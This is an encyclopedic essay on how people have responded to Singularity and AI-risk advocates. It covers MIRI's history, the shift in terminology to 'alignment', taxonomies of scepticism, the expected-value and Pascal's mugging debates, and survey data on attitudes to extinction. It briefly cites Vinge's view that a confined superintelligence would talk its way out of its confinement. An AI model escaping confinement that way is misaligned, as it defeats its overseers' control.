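# Apathy and criticism directed at people who try to influence the Singularity's outcome

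## Who tries to influence the Singularity, and how others respond

The Singularity is a hypothesised point at which machines become smarter than humans and change the world in ways that nobody can predict beforehand. Since about 2000, some people have tried to influence how it turns out through technical research, policy advice, books for the public and, more recently, campaigns to halt AI development. Here, "advocates" refers to all of them. Other people have ignored the advocates, disbelieved them, laughed at them, told them that nobody can steer the Singularity, or worked against them.

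### Three meanings of one word

Many arguments about the Singularity begin because people use the word to mean different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an American AI theorist who had by then written about the subject for a decade, distinguished three schools of thought.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues from history that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up, and people who expect the coming decades to bring only as much change as the past ones will underestimate it. The school's bolder members add that this acceleration is smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The event horizon thesis is that once minds smarter than ours exist, nobody can predict what they will do, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing as well as it does. The intelligence explosion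 is a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence speeds up its own improvement.

In the strong version of the loop that Yudkowsky described, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If one improvement leads to an average of k more, those lead to k² more, and so on. If k is 0.9, the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, and dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. The definition does not establish whether the true value of k is above or below one. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research non-profit Forethought, has since divided the loop into parts. It says better software alone may be enough to drive the explosion, or it may also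 need better chip designs, or more chip production on top of both. Software comes first because training a new model takes much less time than building a factory.

The modest versions of the three theses support one another, but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 conflicts with the event horizon thesis, because it predicts a future that the thesis holds to be unpredictable. It also conflicts with the intelligence explosion thesis, because it assumes a pace of progress that an intelligence explosion would disrupt.

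The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) argued that an intelligence explosion was possible in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which began with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He meant a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and people would never need to invent anything else, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a 1959 IBM lecture, quoted by Stafforini, Good had written that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

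In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked whether people could do anything about the Singularity. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He did not believe governments could prevent it, because each advance in automation brings such an advantage in trade and war that banning it only ensures someone else gets there first. He did not believe confinement would work either, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. But he wrote that "we are the initiators". He thought small actions could have large effects and people could still choose the initial conditions, although it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. Most of the later positions are already in that passage.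 Advocates can build on the freedom to choose the initial conditions, fatalists can build on the inevitability, and critics of the advocates can point to Vinge's admission that the right nudge may be unknown.

### From "Singularitarian" to "alignment"

In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky turned Vinge's question into a programme of work. He defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". He rejected an older definition, which covered anyone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity, because people could meet it just by holding an opinion. His principle of activism required action, and he gave rough values to different levels of effort: 25 per cent for helping when a chance happened to arise, 50 for looking for chances, and 80 for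 planning and creating them. He accepted that activism might consist of waiting for something to do for the time being, but a Singularitarian still had to be willing to act.

Two more principles were part of the definition. Under ultratechnology, followers had to treat the Singularity as a natural event that people bring about by technical means, not as destiny or prophecy. Under globalism, they had to be willing to share everyone else's fate, which excluded anyone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave the rest behind. Other principles only described what most Singularitarians thought. Independence meant that each held the goal personally, without leaders, and would carry on if all the others died. Nonsuppression meant not seeking bans on technologies they feared. Yudkowsky compared seeking such bans to steering a car "by shooting out the tires".

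In the edition revised in 2001, Yudkowsky argued that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He reasoned that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He also argued that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age.

The organisation he founded shared this aim at first. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, and stated on tax forms that its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI that would be good for people. In 2004 the Institute still described itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a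 text that Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* copied out. But according to the timeline, Yudkowsky had already realised, between 2000 and 2003, that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If that is right, speed is not obviously good, because arriving early at a machine with the wrong aims is worse than arriving late. In an undated statement, the Singularity Institute gave its goal as making the consequences good rather than bad, and added that trying would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined.

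The Institute kept its name until January 2013. It had run an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, since 2006, and in December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate body that Kurzweil had helped to start. The deal also required the Institute to give up its name, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. In its announcement, MIRI (2013) gave as a second reason that researchers had told its staff they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". Joshua Fox, a supporter, thought the word "Singularity" had come to mean enthusiasm for gadgets, and he argued in *The Singularity Wars* that it was time to stop using it. A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

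The term "Friendly AI" also gave way to "AI alignment". In *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, a MIRI employee recalls that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested "alignment" to the institute in 2014. MIRI dropped the "value" from Russell's "value alignment" so that nobody would mistake the problem of teaching a machine human values for the whole task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity want. *[Resolved] Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"* traces the word's spread through a newsletter and an online forum in 2018 to Wikipedia in 2020.

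"AI safety" was the more common label for much of this time, and it too was introduced to gain wider acceptance. None of these terms seems to stay respectable for long. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a researcher in the field, quotes a colleague as saying "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

### The advocates in 2026

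By its own account, MIRI was founded to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but it now calls human extinction the default outcome. It says the only reasonable response is to halt AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. In its appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said it moved from technical research to public warning in about 2022. It made its case in 2025 mainly through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

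Besides these campaigners, the field includes researchers and policy staff. Forethought studies the transition to superintelligence, and in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) it sought $3.9 million for work on topics such as AI-enabled coups. MIRI has had a technical governance team since 2024. Many advocates work inside the companies that build the systems. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) counted DeepMind and OpenAI among the places that did safety research. Some of these employees leave in protest, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026.

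People who try to influence the Singularity have modest funding for such an aim. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million, and calls this the strongest fundraising result in the institute's history. Together with separate major new donations, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

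An employee who makes a company's next model safer and a campaigner who wants the company to stop building it are both trying to influence the Singularity's outcome, but each may think the other is doing harm. A fair criticism of one may not apply to the other at all.

### Five responses

Indifference is the absence of a response. Indifferent people may never have heard of the issue, or may agree that it sounds serious but do nothing differently.

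Disbelief is a judgement about the facts, and it can be partial. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, accepts in *The Singularity Is Far* that superintelligent machines may exist in a century. He thinks this is less likely than his readers suppose, and that it is no reason to neglect war, poverty or disease. In 2009, a panel of the main American association of AI researchers also reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about it.

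Ridicule means mocking the idea or the people who hold it, with or without giving an argument. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 of a fourth, mocking sense of "Singularity", in which some crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing". Yampolskiy collected epithets from published criticism, including "technopanic", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse".

Fatalists accept that something enormous may be coming but believe that nobody can change it. Someone who doubts that safe AI is possible is a fatalist only if they also think that nobody can stop unsafe AI.

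Opposition differs from all of these because opponents want the advocates to fail, or at least to change course. Sometimes the motive is practical. Yampolskiy recounts that senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about its effect on research funding.

One person can respond in several of these ways at once, which makes it hard to tell exactly what they reject. For example, someone who dismisses MIRI's current position might reject its claim that, on the present course, smarter-than-human AI will by default cause human extinction, its plan to stop AI development, or the small, recognisable group of people behind both.

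Some people reject the claim but respect those who make it. The journalist John Horgan introduced his interview with Yudkowsky, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, by counting him among "smart people who believe things I find preposterous". Others take the danger seriously but reject the plan. Vinge thought extinction was possible and prohibition useless, and Yudkowsky in 2000, when he held a principle of nonsuppression, would have opposed what MIRI asks for now. Still others object mainly to the people the advocates associate with. On the blog mathbabe, *Singularity Institute and Google what are their plans* (2013) treats Kurzweil, the Institute and Google's leadership as one suspect circle, in which the Singularity will be "a very special moment for some parts of humanity".

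These rejections need different evidence. The manners of people who ask whether machines can improve themselves quickly have almost no bearing on the answer. Their judgement matters slightly more. If the only people who believe a claim reason badly about everything else, an outsider has some reason to discount it, but less if the outsider can check the argument directly, as anyone can with Good's. A plan can also be bad even if the claim behind it is sound.

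### Two surveys and the word "denialism"

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed to be the first taxonomy of objections to concern about AI risk. He lists thirty-five objections under six headings. Thirteen are technical, such as "we can always just turn it off" or "superintelligence is impossible". The rest are about priorities, safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous matters. He also borrows Russell's division of the objections he hears from technical audiences into three kinds: the problem cannot be real; it is real but we should not try to solve it; and it surely has an easy fix. The second kind is useful because it includes people who don't fit a simple split between believers and unbelievers.

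The survey is a valuable catalogue, but its terms are less neutral than its headings. Yampolskiy defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or "unwarranted doubt" that contradicts the scientific consensus, on the model of climate change denial. He mainly means the consensus of the AI safety community, which people mostly join because they are already worried, whereas people don't have to believe in global warming to become climatologists. He also includes the 2009 panel, whose members were experts in AI and were not persuaded. He answers that being an expert in AI doesn't make someone an expert in AI safety. This is a fair point about specialisation, but it leaves worried people as the only qualified judges. He lists the objection that most AI researchers are not worried under "biased objections", although it is a factual claim that a poll of researchers could test.

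He concedes that the sceptics are "very smart, ethical human beings". He also reserves the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, because the evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet run the experiment.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, extended the catalogue of objections and redefined the distinction between sceptics and denialists. In their usage, a sceptic admits some danger but doubts its extent, while a denialist dismisses the danger or holds that the benefits far outweigh it. An enthusiast who accepts that AI carries real risks but judges them worth taking could therefore count as a denialist without denying any facts. They sort objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which leaves no category for an objection that turns out to be correct.

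Advocates wrote both surveys, which are a good guide to what opponents argue but a poor guide to whether the opponents are right. Because the surveys collect arguments, they contain little about people who have none. Yampolskiy notes that denial is often implicit, when people accept the risk but fail to act on it. "Denial" is a harsh word for this response, which may be the most common one.

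## The moral case for trying to influence the outcome

People who accept that AI could be catastrophic and carry on as before are making a moral mistake only if there is a good argument for acting. The advocates' argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its four premises are that a great deal depends on how the arrival of superintelligence turns out, that the outcome is not fixed, that some kinds of effort would improve the odds of a good outcome, and that few people are making that effort, so one more person or donation can still make a difference.

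Three of the questions are factual, even if nobody can settle them yet: whether the outcome is open, whether effort helps, and how many people are already at work. The premise about the stakes is partly moral. How many people a catastrophe would kill is a factual question, but facts alone cannot establish whether it is also a loss that their descendants would never be born.

The argument also needs two moral assumptions that often go unstated. One is that people who are unsure what their actions will achieve should go by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The other is that being able to do a lot of good gives a person a strong reason to do it, even if it interferes somewhat with their other commitments. Someone could agree with MIRI on every fact and still reject either assumption.

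The premise that few people are trying to influence the outcome has weakened with time. In 2000 the Singularity Institute was almost alone in working on the problem, but AI companies now employ their own safety researchers. The number of people matters because the first to work on a problem can usually take the easiest parts, so each later person adds less.

### The size of the future

The best-known argument that the stakes are very large comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people could live if humanity settled the group of galaxies around our own. He assumed that the group contains 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second. That would be enough to simulate 10³⁸ people at once, so each century of delay loses about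 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ per second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also calculated the loss with ten billion biological humans around each star, and it was still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom argued that reducing risk matters more than hurrying, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone could cause or prevent last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe, which would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, would mean losing the whole future. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years", because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years. In his view, people who want to maximise total welfare should therefore make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two,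 three and four".

Yudkowsky had argued for speed only two or three years earlier. Bostrom's comparison shows why someone moved by such large stakes might give up speed for safety. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" in his title for what is lost through delay, but later writers often use it for what humanity would lose by never expanding at all, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

The conclusion does not depend on strict utilitarianism. Bostrom thought it would follow from any view that adds up the good in different people's lives and does not value a life less because it comes later, and that it could still hold if both conditions were weakened somewhat. This makes him a forerunner of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority now. His conclusion is that reducing the risk matters more than anything else if people can reduce it, but the paper contains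 no evidence that they can.

### Counting only people alive now

The argument can also be made by counting only people alive today. In an example with invented numbers, 8 billion people are alive, AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all of them, and some effort would remove one millionth of that risk. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion × 0.1, or 800 million. The effort would save one millionth of that, or 800 lives in expectation, although it would only lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9.99999 per cent.

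Whether saving 800 lives justifies the effort depends on how much it costs. David Thorstad, a philosopher who is sceptical of longtermism, uses malaria prevention as a benchmark. His paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life. At that price, saving 800 lives with bed nets would cost $4 million, so the imaginary effort is a better use of money if it costs less.

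The $3.4 million from MIRI's 2025 fundraiser would save 680 lives if spent on bed nets. To match that, MIRI would have to use the money to remove slightly less than one millionth of a 10 per cent risk. That reduction seems small, but nobody knows how to measure whether an organisation has achieved it. If MIRI removed only one billionth of the risk, it would save less than one life in expectation. Its work could also increase the risk, and some philosophers think that we are clueless about the long-run effects of nearly everything we do.

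### Pascal's mugging

The 800 lives are an average, because the effort in the example has a one in ten million chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Critics often compare acting on such odds to Pascal's wager, the argument that the chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents, all 3s, more than seven trillion layers high. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But the usual formal methods give lower probabilities to more complicated hypotheses, and this number is short to write down, so the probability shrinks far more slowly than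 the number of victims grows. Going by expected value, one should pay. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. He worried that an AI might act on this calculation where a person would dismiss the threat.

Philosophers call the willingness to pay in such cases "fanaticism". *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, defines it as the view that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, some better outcome at that probability is worth more than the first outcome for certain. Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. In one of the chapter's examples, you have a year to live and the devil offers you a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1 per cent cut in the odds, then a thousand, and each trade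 looks worthwhile. After some 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. To reject fanaticism, you must believe either that at some point no increase in the reward can make up for a tiny drop in the odds, or that a series of improvements can leave you no better off than when you started.

The chapter also shows that some of the principles behind fanaticism conflict. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, which creates 2ⁿ happy lives if it takes n tosses. A second game creates one life fewer for every n, so it is clearly worse. If distant events that we cannot affect make no difference to which choice is better, then playing the better game both on Earth and on a distant planet must be better than playing the worse one in both places. But both options can create the same total number of lives. If both places use the same coin, the better game creates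 4, 8, 16 and so on in total. In the worse game, a penny toss can also decide which place gets one life and which gets twice the better game's number minus one. Each place still has the right odds for the worse game, yet the total is again 4, 8, 16 and so on. A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle about distant events to games with finitely many outcomes, but then has to explain why it fails for other games.

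An obvious alternative is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold and concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

#### Which probability is small?

Most advocates deny that their case depends on tiny probabilities. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, wrote that most people who work on AI safety think they have a low but real chance of affecting the outcome, as a voter does in an election or an extra researcher does in the search for a malaria cure. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people in the field, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and occasionally 99. It offers a guess of about 1 per cent, which is still an ordinary probability, roughly that of having red hair.

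Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that the case for acting depends on the probability that you make a difference, however large the danger is. He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. The 50 per cent risk of hell is no reason to pay a stranger in an alley who claims he can influence the toss. Thornley nevertheless thinks that people working on AI have a high enough chance of making a difference, because a few companies and officials make the important decisions and individuals can reach them. In the discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a reader asked him to estimate that chance, given everyone else who is trying to affect the same outcome. This is the right question to ask, but advocates rarely give a number in reply.

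One early talk in support of the Singularity Institute estimated the chance that current work would save humanity from AI. The speaker gave an 80 per cent chance that AI would eventually arrive, an 80 per cent chance that it would kill everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40 per cent chance that people would manage to build safeguards, and a 30 per cent chance that current work would be the reason they managed. These multiply to between 7 and 8 per cent. In a forum comment headed *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, Yudkowsky did not endorse every step but said that sane people act on such odds when they start internet companies. He also said that he would not take up a long-term project for a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. A critic replied that the 30 per cent was far too high, because it meant that whether humanity survived depended on funding this one organisation,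 which had not shown that it was impressive at anything else. The critic had a point, since the whole estimate depends on that figure and the speaker had no track record to base it on.

But Yudkowsky was right that each extra dollar given to any large project has only a tiny chance of being decisive, and that this alone doesn't make the project a Pascal's wager. Suppose a million people each made the effort in the example, and their effects added up. Together they would remove the 10 per cent risk. If each of them decided that one in ten million was too small a chance to act on, they would all face a danger they could have removed. A million people who paid the mugger, by contrast, would still have almost no chance of saving anyone. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* made the related point that the debate is often about what a society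 or government should do, and that a high risk is reason enough for strong action where such action could greatly reduce it.

The remaining concern is the quality of the estimates. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, warned of "Pascal's scams", in which people act on low probabilities that mostly reflect a lack of information. A related problem is the optimiser's curse, in which someone who picks the option with the highest estimate from among many tends to pick one they have overestimated. The error is likely to be larger when the evidence is worse. Cohen objects in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety* that one could speculate just as plausibly that AI will bring utopia and that we should build it as soon as possible. That reply works against the mugger, because there is no reason to think that paying him is safer than refusing. For AI, people would have to compare the two stories, and they might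 find one much more plausible than the other.

### A danger that returns every century

A reader of *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* objected that critics meant the probability that the future will hold septillions of people, not the probability of extinction. A high risk of extinction makes such a populous future less likely. Thorstad's paper, a later version of which appeared in a journal as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), works this out in detail.

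Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of going extinct in every century. Its chance of surviving the first century is 0.8, the first two 0.64, the first three 0.512, and so on. These chances add up to 0.8/0.2, or 4 expected centuries. If people halved the risk in this century and left all later risks unchanged, the sum would be 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so an enormous achievement would add only half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century. The billions of years in Bostrom's calculation barely affect the result, because a species that runs a 20 per cent risk every century has about one chance in a thousand of lasting thirty centuries.

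Thorstad traces the problem to a confusion between the risk in one period and the cumulative risk over many. If the risk per century is r, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Bostrom claimed in 2013 that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, even if humanity never left Earth. That figure follows from his assumption of 10¹⁶ future lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put it at 15 to 20 per cent for this one. Every generation for ten million centuries would have to be that careful, and people alive today have some control over the risk only in this century.

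Removing one percentage point from this century's risk adds a century of expected survival if the risk is 1 per cent in every century, but only five years if it is 20 per cent. Advocates who stress how dangerous the world is may therefore be weakening the longtermist part of their case.

Thorstad also thinks the usual estimates ignore demography. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, and the number is falling. One projection he cites implies that if it settled at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even if nothing wiped humanity out.

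Advocates can reply that the risk will not stay constant. If it is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, getting through the present is worth a great deal. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. In a summary for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, he says that only this hypothesis offers a viable way to believe both that existential risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value, and he thinks it is unlikely to be true. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) answers that the hypothesis only has to be possible. Very advanced AI might end the danger of extinction for good. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a nearly riskless state is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that humanity would live to reach it, the value of preventing extinction falls by a factor of a hundred, which makes little difference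 when the starting value is a number like 10¹⁶.

The table applies each of these assumptions to the hypothetical effort, which lowers this century's risk of extinction by one in ten million. The results come from simple multiplication.

| Assumption about the future | Expected lives saved or made possible |
|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people alive now count | 800 |
| 20 to 30 billion more people will be born | 2,000 to 3,000, besides the 800 |
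| 20% risk in every century, with ten billion people in each | 5,000 |
| 1% chance of a secure future with 10¹⁶ lives | 10 million |
| Certainty of a secure future with 10¹⁶ lives | 1 billion |

On Thorstad's assumptions, counting future people makes the case several times stronger, not trillions of times stronger. The larger estimates depend almost entirely on the chance of lasting safety. Bentham's Bulldog is right that this chance need not be high, and Thorstad's doubts do not show that it is below 1 per cent. But the 1 per cent figure is a guess, and the argument now needs a further premise, that superintelligence, if it goes well, would protect humanity from all other threats.

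### People who may never exist

The large numbers so far depend on the assumption that creating happy people is good. Many people think that morality is about making people happy, and that it is no loss to anyone if a happy person is never born. Philosophers call such views person-affecting. In the version Bostrom considered, our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist, and extinction is bad only because of what it does to them, not because it prevents future lives.

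On a strict person-affecting view, the far future gives us almost no reason to do anything, because nearly everything we do changes who will be born. A different policy leads couples to meet or conceive at different times, and so to have different children. The people who live two centuries from now under one policy will therefore not be the people who would have lived under another, so neither policy makes any of them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

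On this view, Bostrom calculated, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this put it in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing the risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Where a person should put their effort would then depend on what they were best placed to do.

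He added that if the Singularity might come soon enough to give living people extremely long and good lives, they have far more than 40 years to lose. They also have a reason to want it early, since most of them will otherwise die of old age first. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore weigh speed against safety, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian would always choose safety.

Advocates can reply that the view is false, because it implies that a generation does nothing wrong if it poisons the planet for people born two centuries later who would not otherwise have existed, as long as their lives are still worth living. Most people find this hard to accept. But it shows only that we should care about the lives of whoever will exist, which doesn't require believing that it is important for there to be more people. Advocates can instead accept the view and argue from the interests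 of people alive now.

Other moral objections apply even to someone who gives future people full weight. Thorstad lists several, including that people may give special weight to their own lives and projects, that duties to repair past injustice may come first, and that it may be reasonable to avoid risky or ambiguous gambles even when their expected value is high. He doubts that most of these can succeed if reducing existential risk is many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, but they become much stronger if that advantage is smaller.

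### What remains without longtermism

Yudkowsky would not want to base the case on people alive now. In the same forum comment, he called 7 billion "a stupidly low number" for the stakes, because he thought the value of future galaxies outweighed everything else. He suspected that people used that figure to make the lives saved per dollar look reasonable in human terms.

But the smaller number is enough to support the conclusion that most of the public argument is about. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone means 800 million expected deaths, and a 1 per cent chance means 80 million. If either estimate is roughly right and governments could remove a good part of the risk, they have a very strong reason to act. That reason does not depend on future generations, galaxies, simulated people or any unusual theory of ethics.

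Without longtermism, advocates can't claim that their cause outranks all others. A donor has to compare the AI safety organisation with bed nets, and the comparison depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody knows. Bostrom's trade also loses its justification, because no one alive now would benefit from a future that was one percentage point safer but arrived ten million years later. Even a fifty-year delay would be too long for most of them.

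## Why many people are indifferent

Many people who do nothing about the Singularity may be unmoved by a danger they already believe in. In recent surveys in the United States and China, about three-quarters of participants put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 1 per cent or more. Most of them also thought that extinction would be bad. If even a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is a strong reason to act, one would expect these people to treat it as urgent, but American participants ranked healthcare and poverty well ahead of extinction among the issues that society should deal with.

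### What people believe about extinction

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and 251 Americans in 2024 for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In each sample, 66 to 70 per cent said it would be bad if humanity went extinct within a hundred years, 21 to 27 per cent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. The samples were small, came from online panels and predate the AI events of 2025 and 2026, so they are a rough guide to what people think now.

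How much priority people gave to preventing extinction depended on the question. In the first American sample, 63 per cent agreed that it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median participant guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing the risk and thought that it should spend 11 per cent. But when the 2024 sample had to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about its rank than about that of any other issue. The ranking is probably the better measure of indifference, because it made participants weigh extinction against other issues.

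One explanation is that people think extinction is too unlikely to be society's top priority. The median American estimated the chance at 5 per cent this century, and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent. For extinction to become the top priority, the median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent. These thresholds are very high, since even a 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

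Coleman and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether changing how people reason about such numbers would change their priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half the participants first imagined a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about extinction. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, presumably because it made the difference in scale obvious. But it had no detectable effect on how strongly people favoured work to prevent extinction over five ordinary issues, such as healthcare and education.

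In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a short course in expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most of them got the practice problems right. The course did not change their thresholds or priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent.

The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever they believe about probabilities. Their own data give some reason to doubt this. Participants who received no special prompt or training leaned slightly towards work on extinction in the first experiment and slightly towards the ordinary issues in the second. The two groups answered nearly the same question two months apart, and the gap between them was more than one point on a seven-point scale. The order or wording of the earlier questions may have moved people more than either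 experiment's intervention.

The researchers also acknowledge a simpler possibility. People may think that society could reduce the risk in principle but doubt that anyone knows how, or that the reduction would be large enough to justify the cost. Neither experiment tried to change these doubts. As Thornley points out about AI, money is worth spending only if it makes a difference, however likely the disaster is.

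### Eighty per cent or everyone

Another explanation is that people don't see why extinction would be much worse than other huge disasters. In a thought experiment, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could still have a long future.

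*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a series of studies based on the thought experiment, with 2,507 participants drawn from the British public, the American public and students at Oxford. The researchers left the type of catastrophe unspecified and changed 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Those who chose the second were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

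Some participants saw an altered version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. In a fourth, utopian version, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived. The researchers also gave the basic and utopian versions to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

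| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not used | not used |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not used | not used |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not used | not used |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The figures are the percentages of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. The main pattern appeared in all three lay samples, so it is fairly reliable, although the sterility version's effect was not statistically significant in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and partly overlook the future that extinction would prevent.

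The most common answer is defensible, however. With 8 billion people alive, the first catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill 1.6 billion more. Someone who counts deaths will say that the first difference is greater, and so will someone who has thought carefully about ethics and concluded that it is no loss if future people never exist. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so neglect of the future explains some of the answers. But even after reading it, half of the British participants and about 60 per cent of the Americans said the first difference was greater. The utopian version is harder to interpret, because it gave people new information about how good the future would be.

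These results help to explain why Bostrom's argument about the size of the future persuades so few people. They are less useful for explaining indifference to AI, because someone who cares only about the people an AI catastrophe would kill still has a very strong reason to prevent it.

### Feelings that do not grow with the numbers

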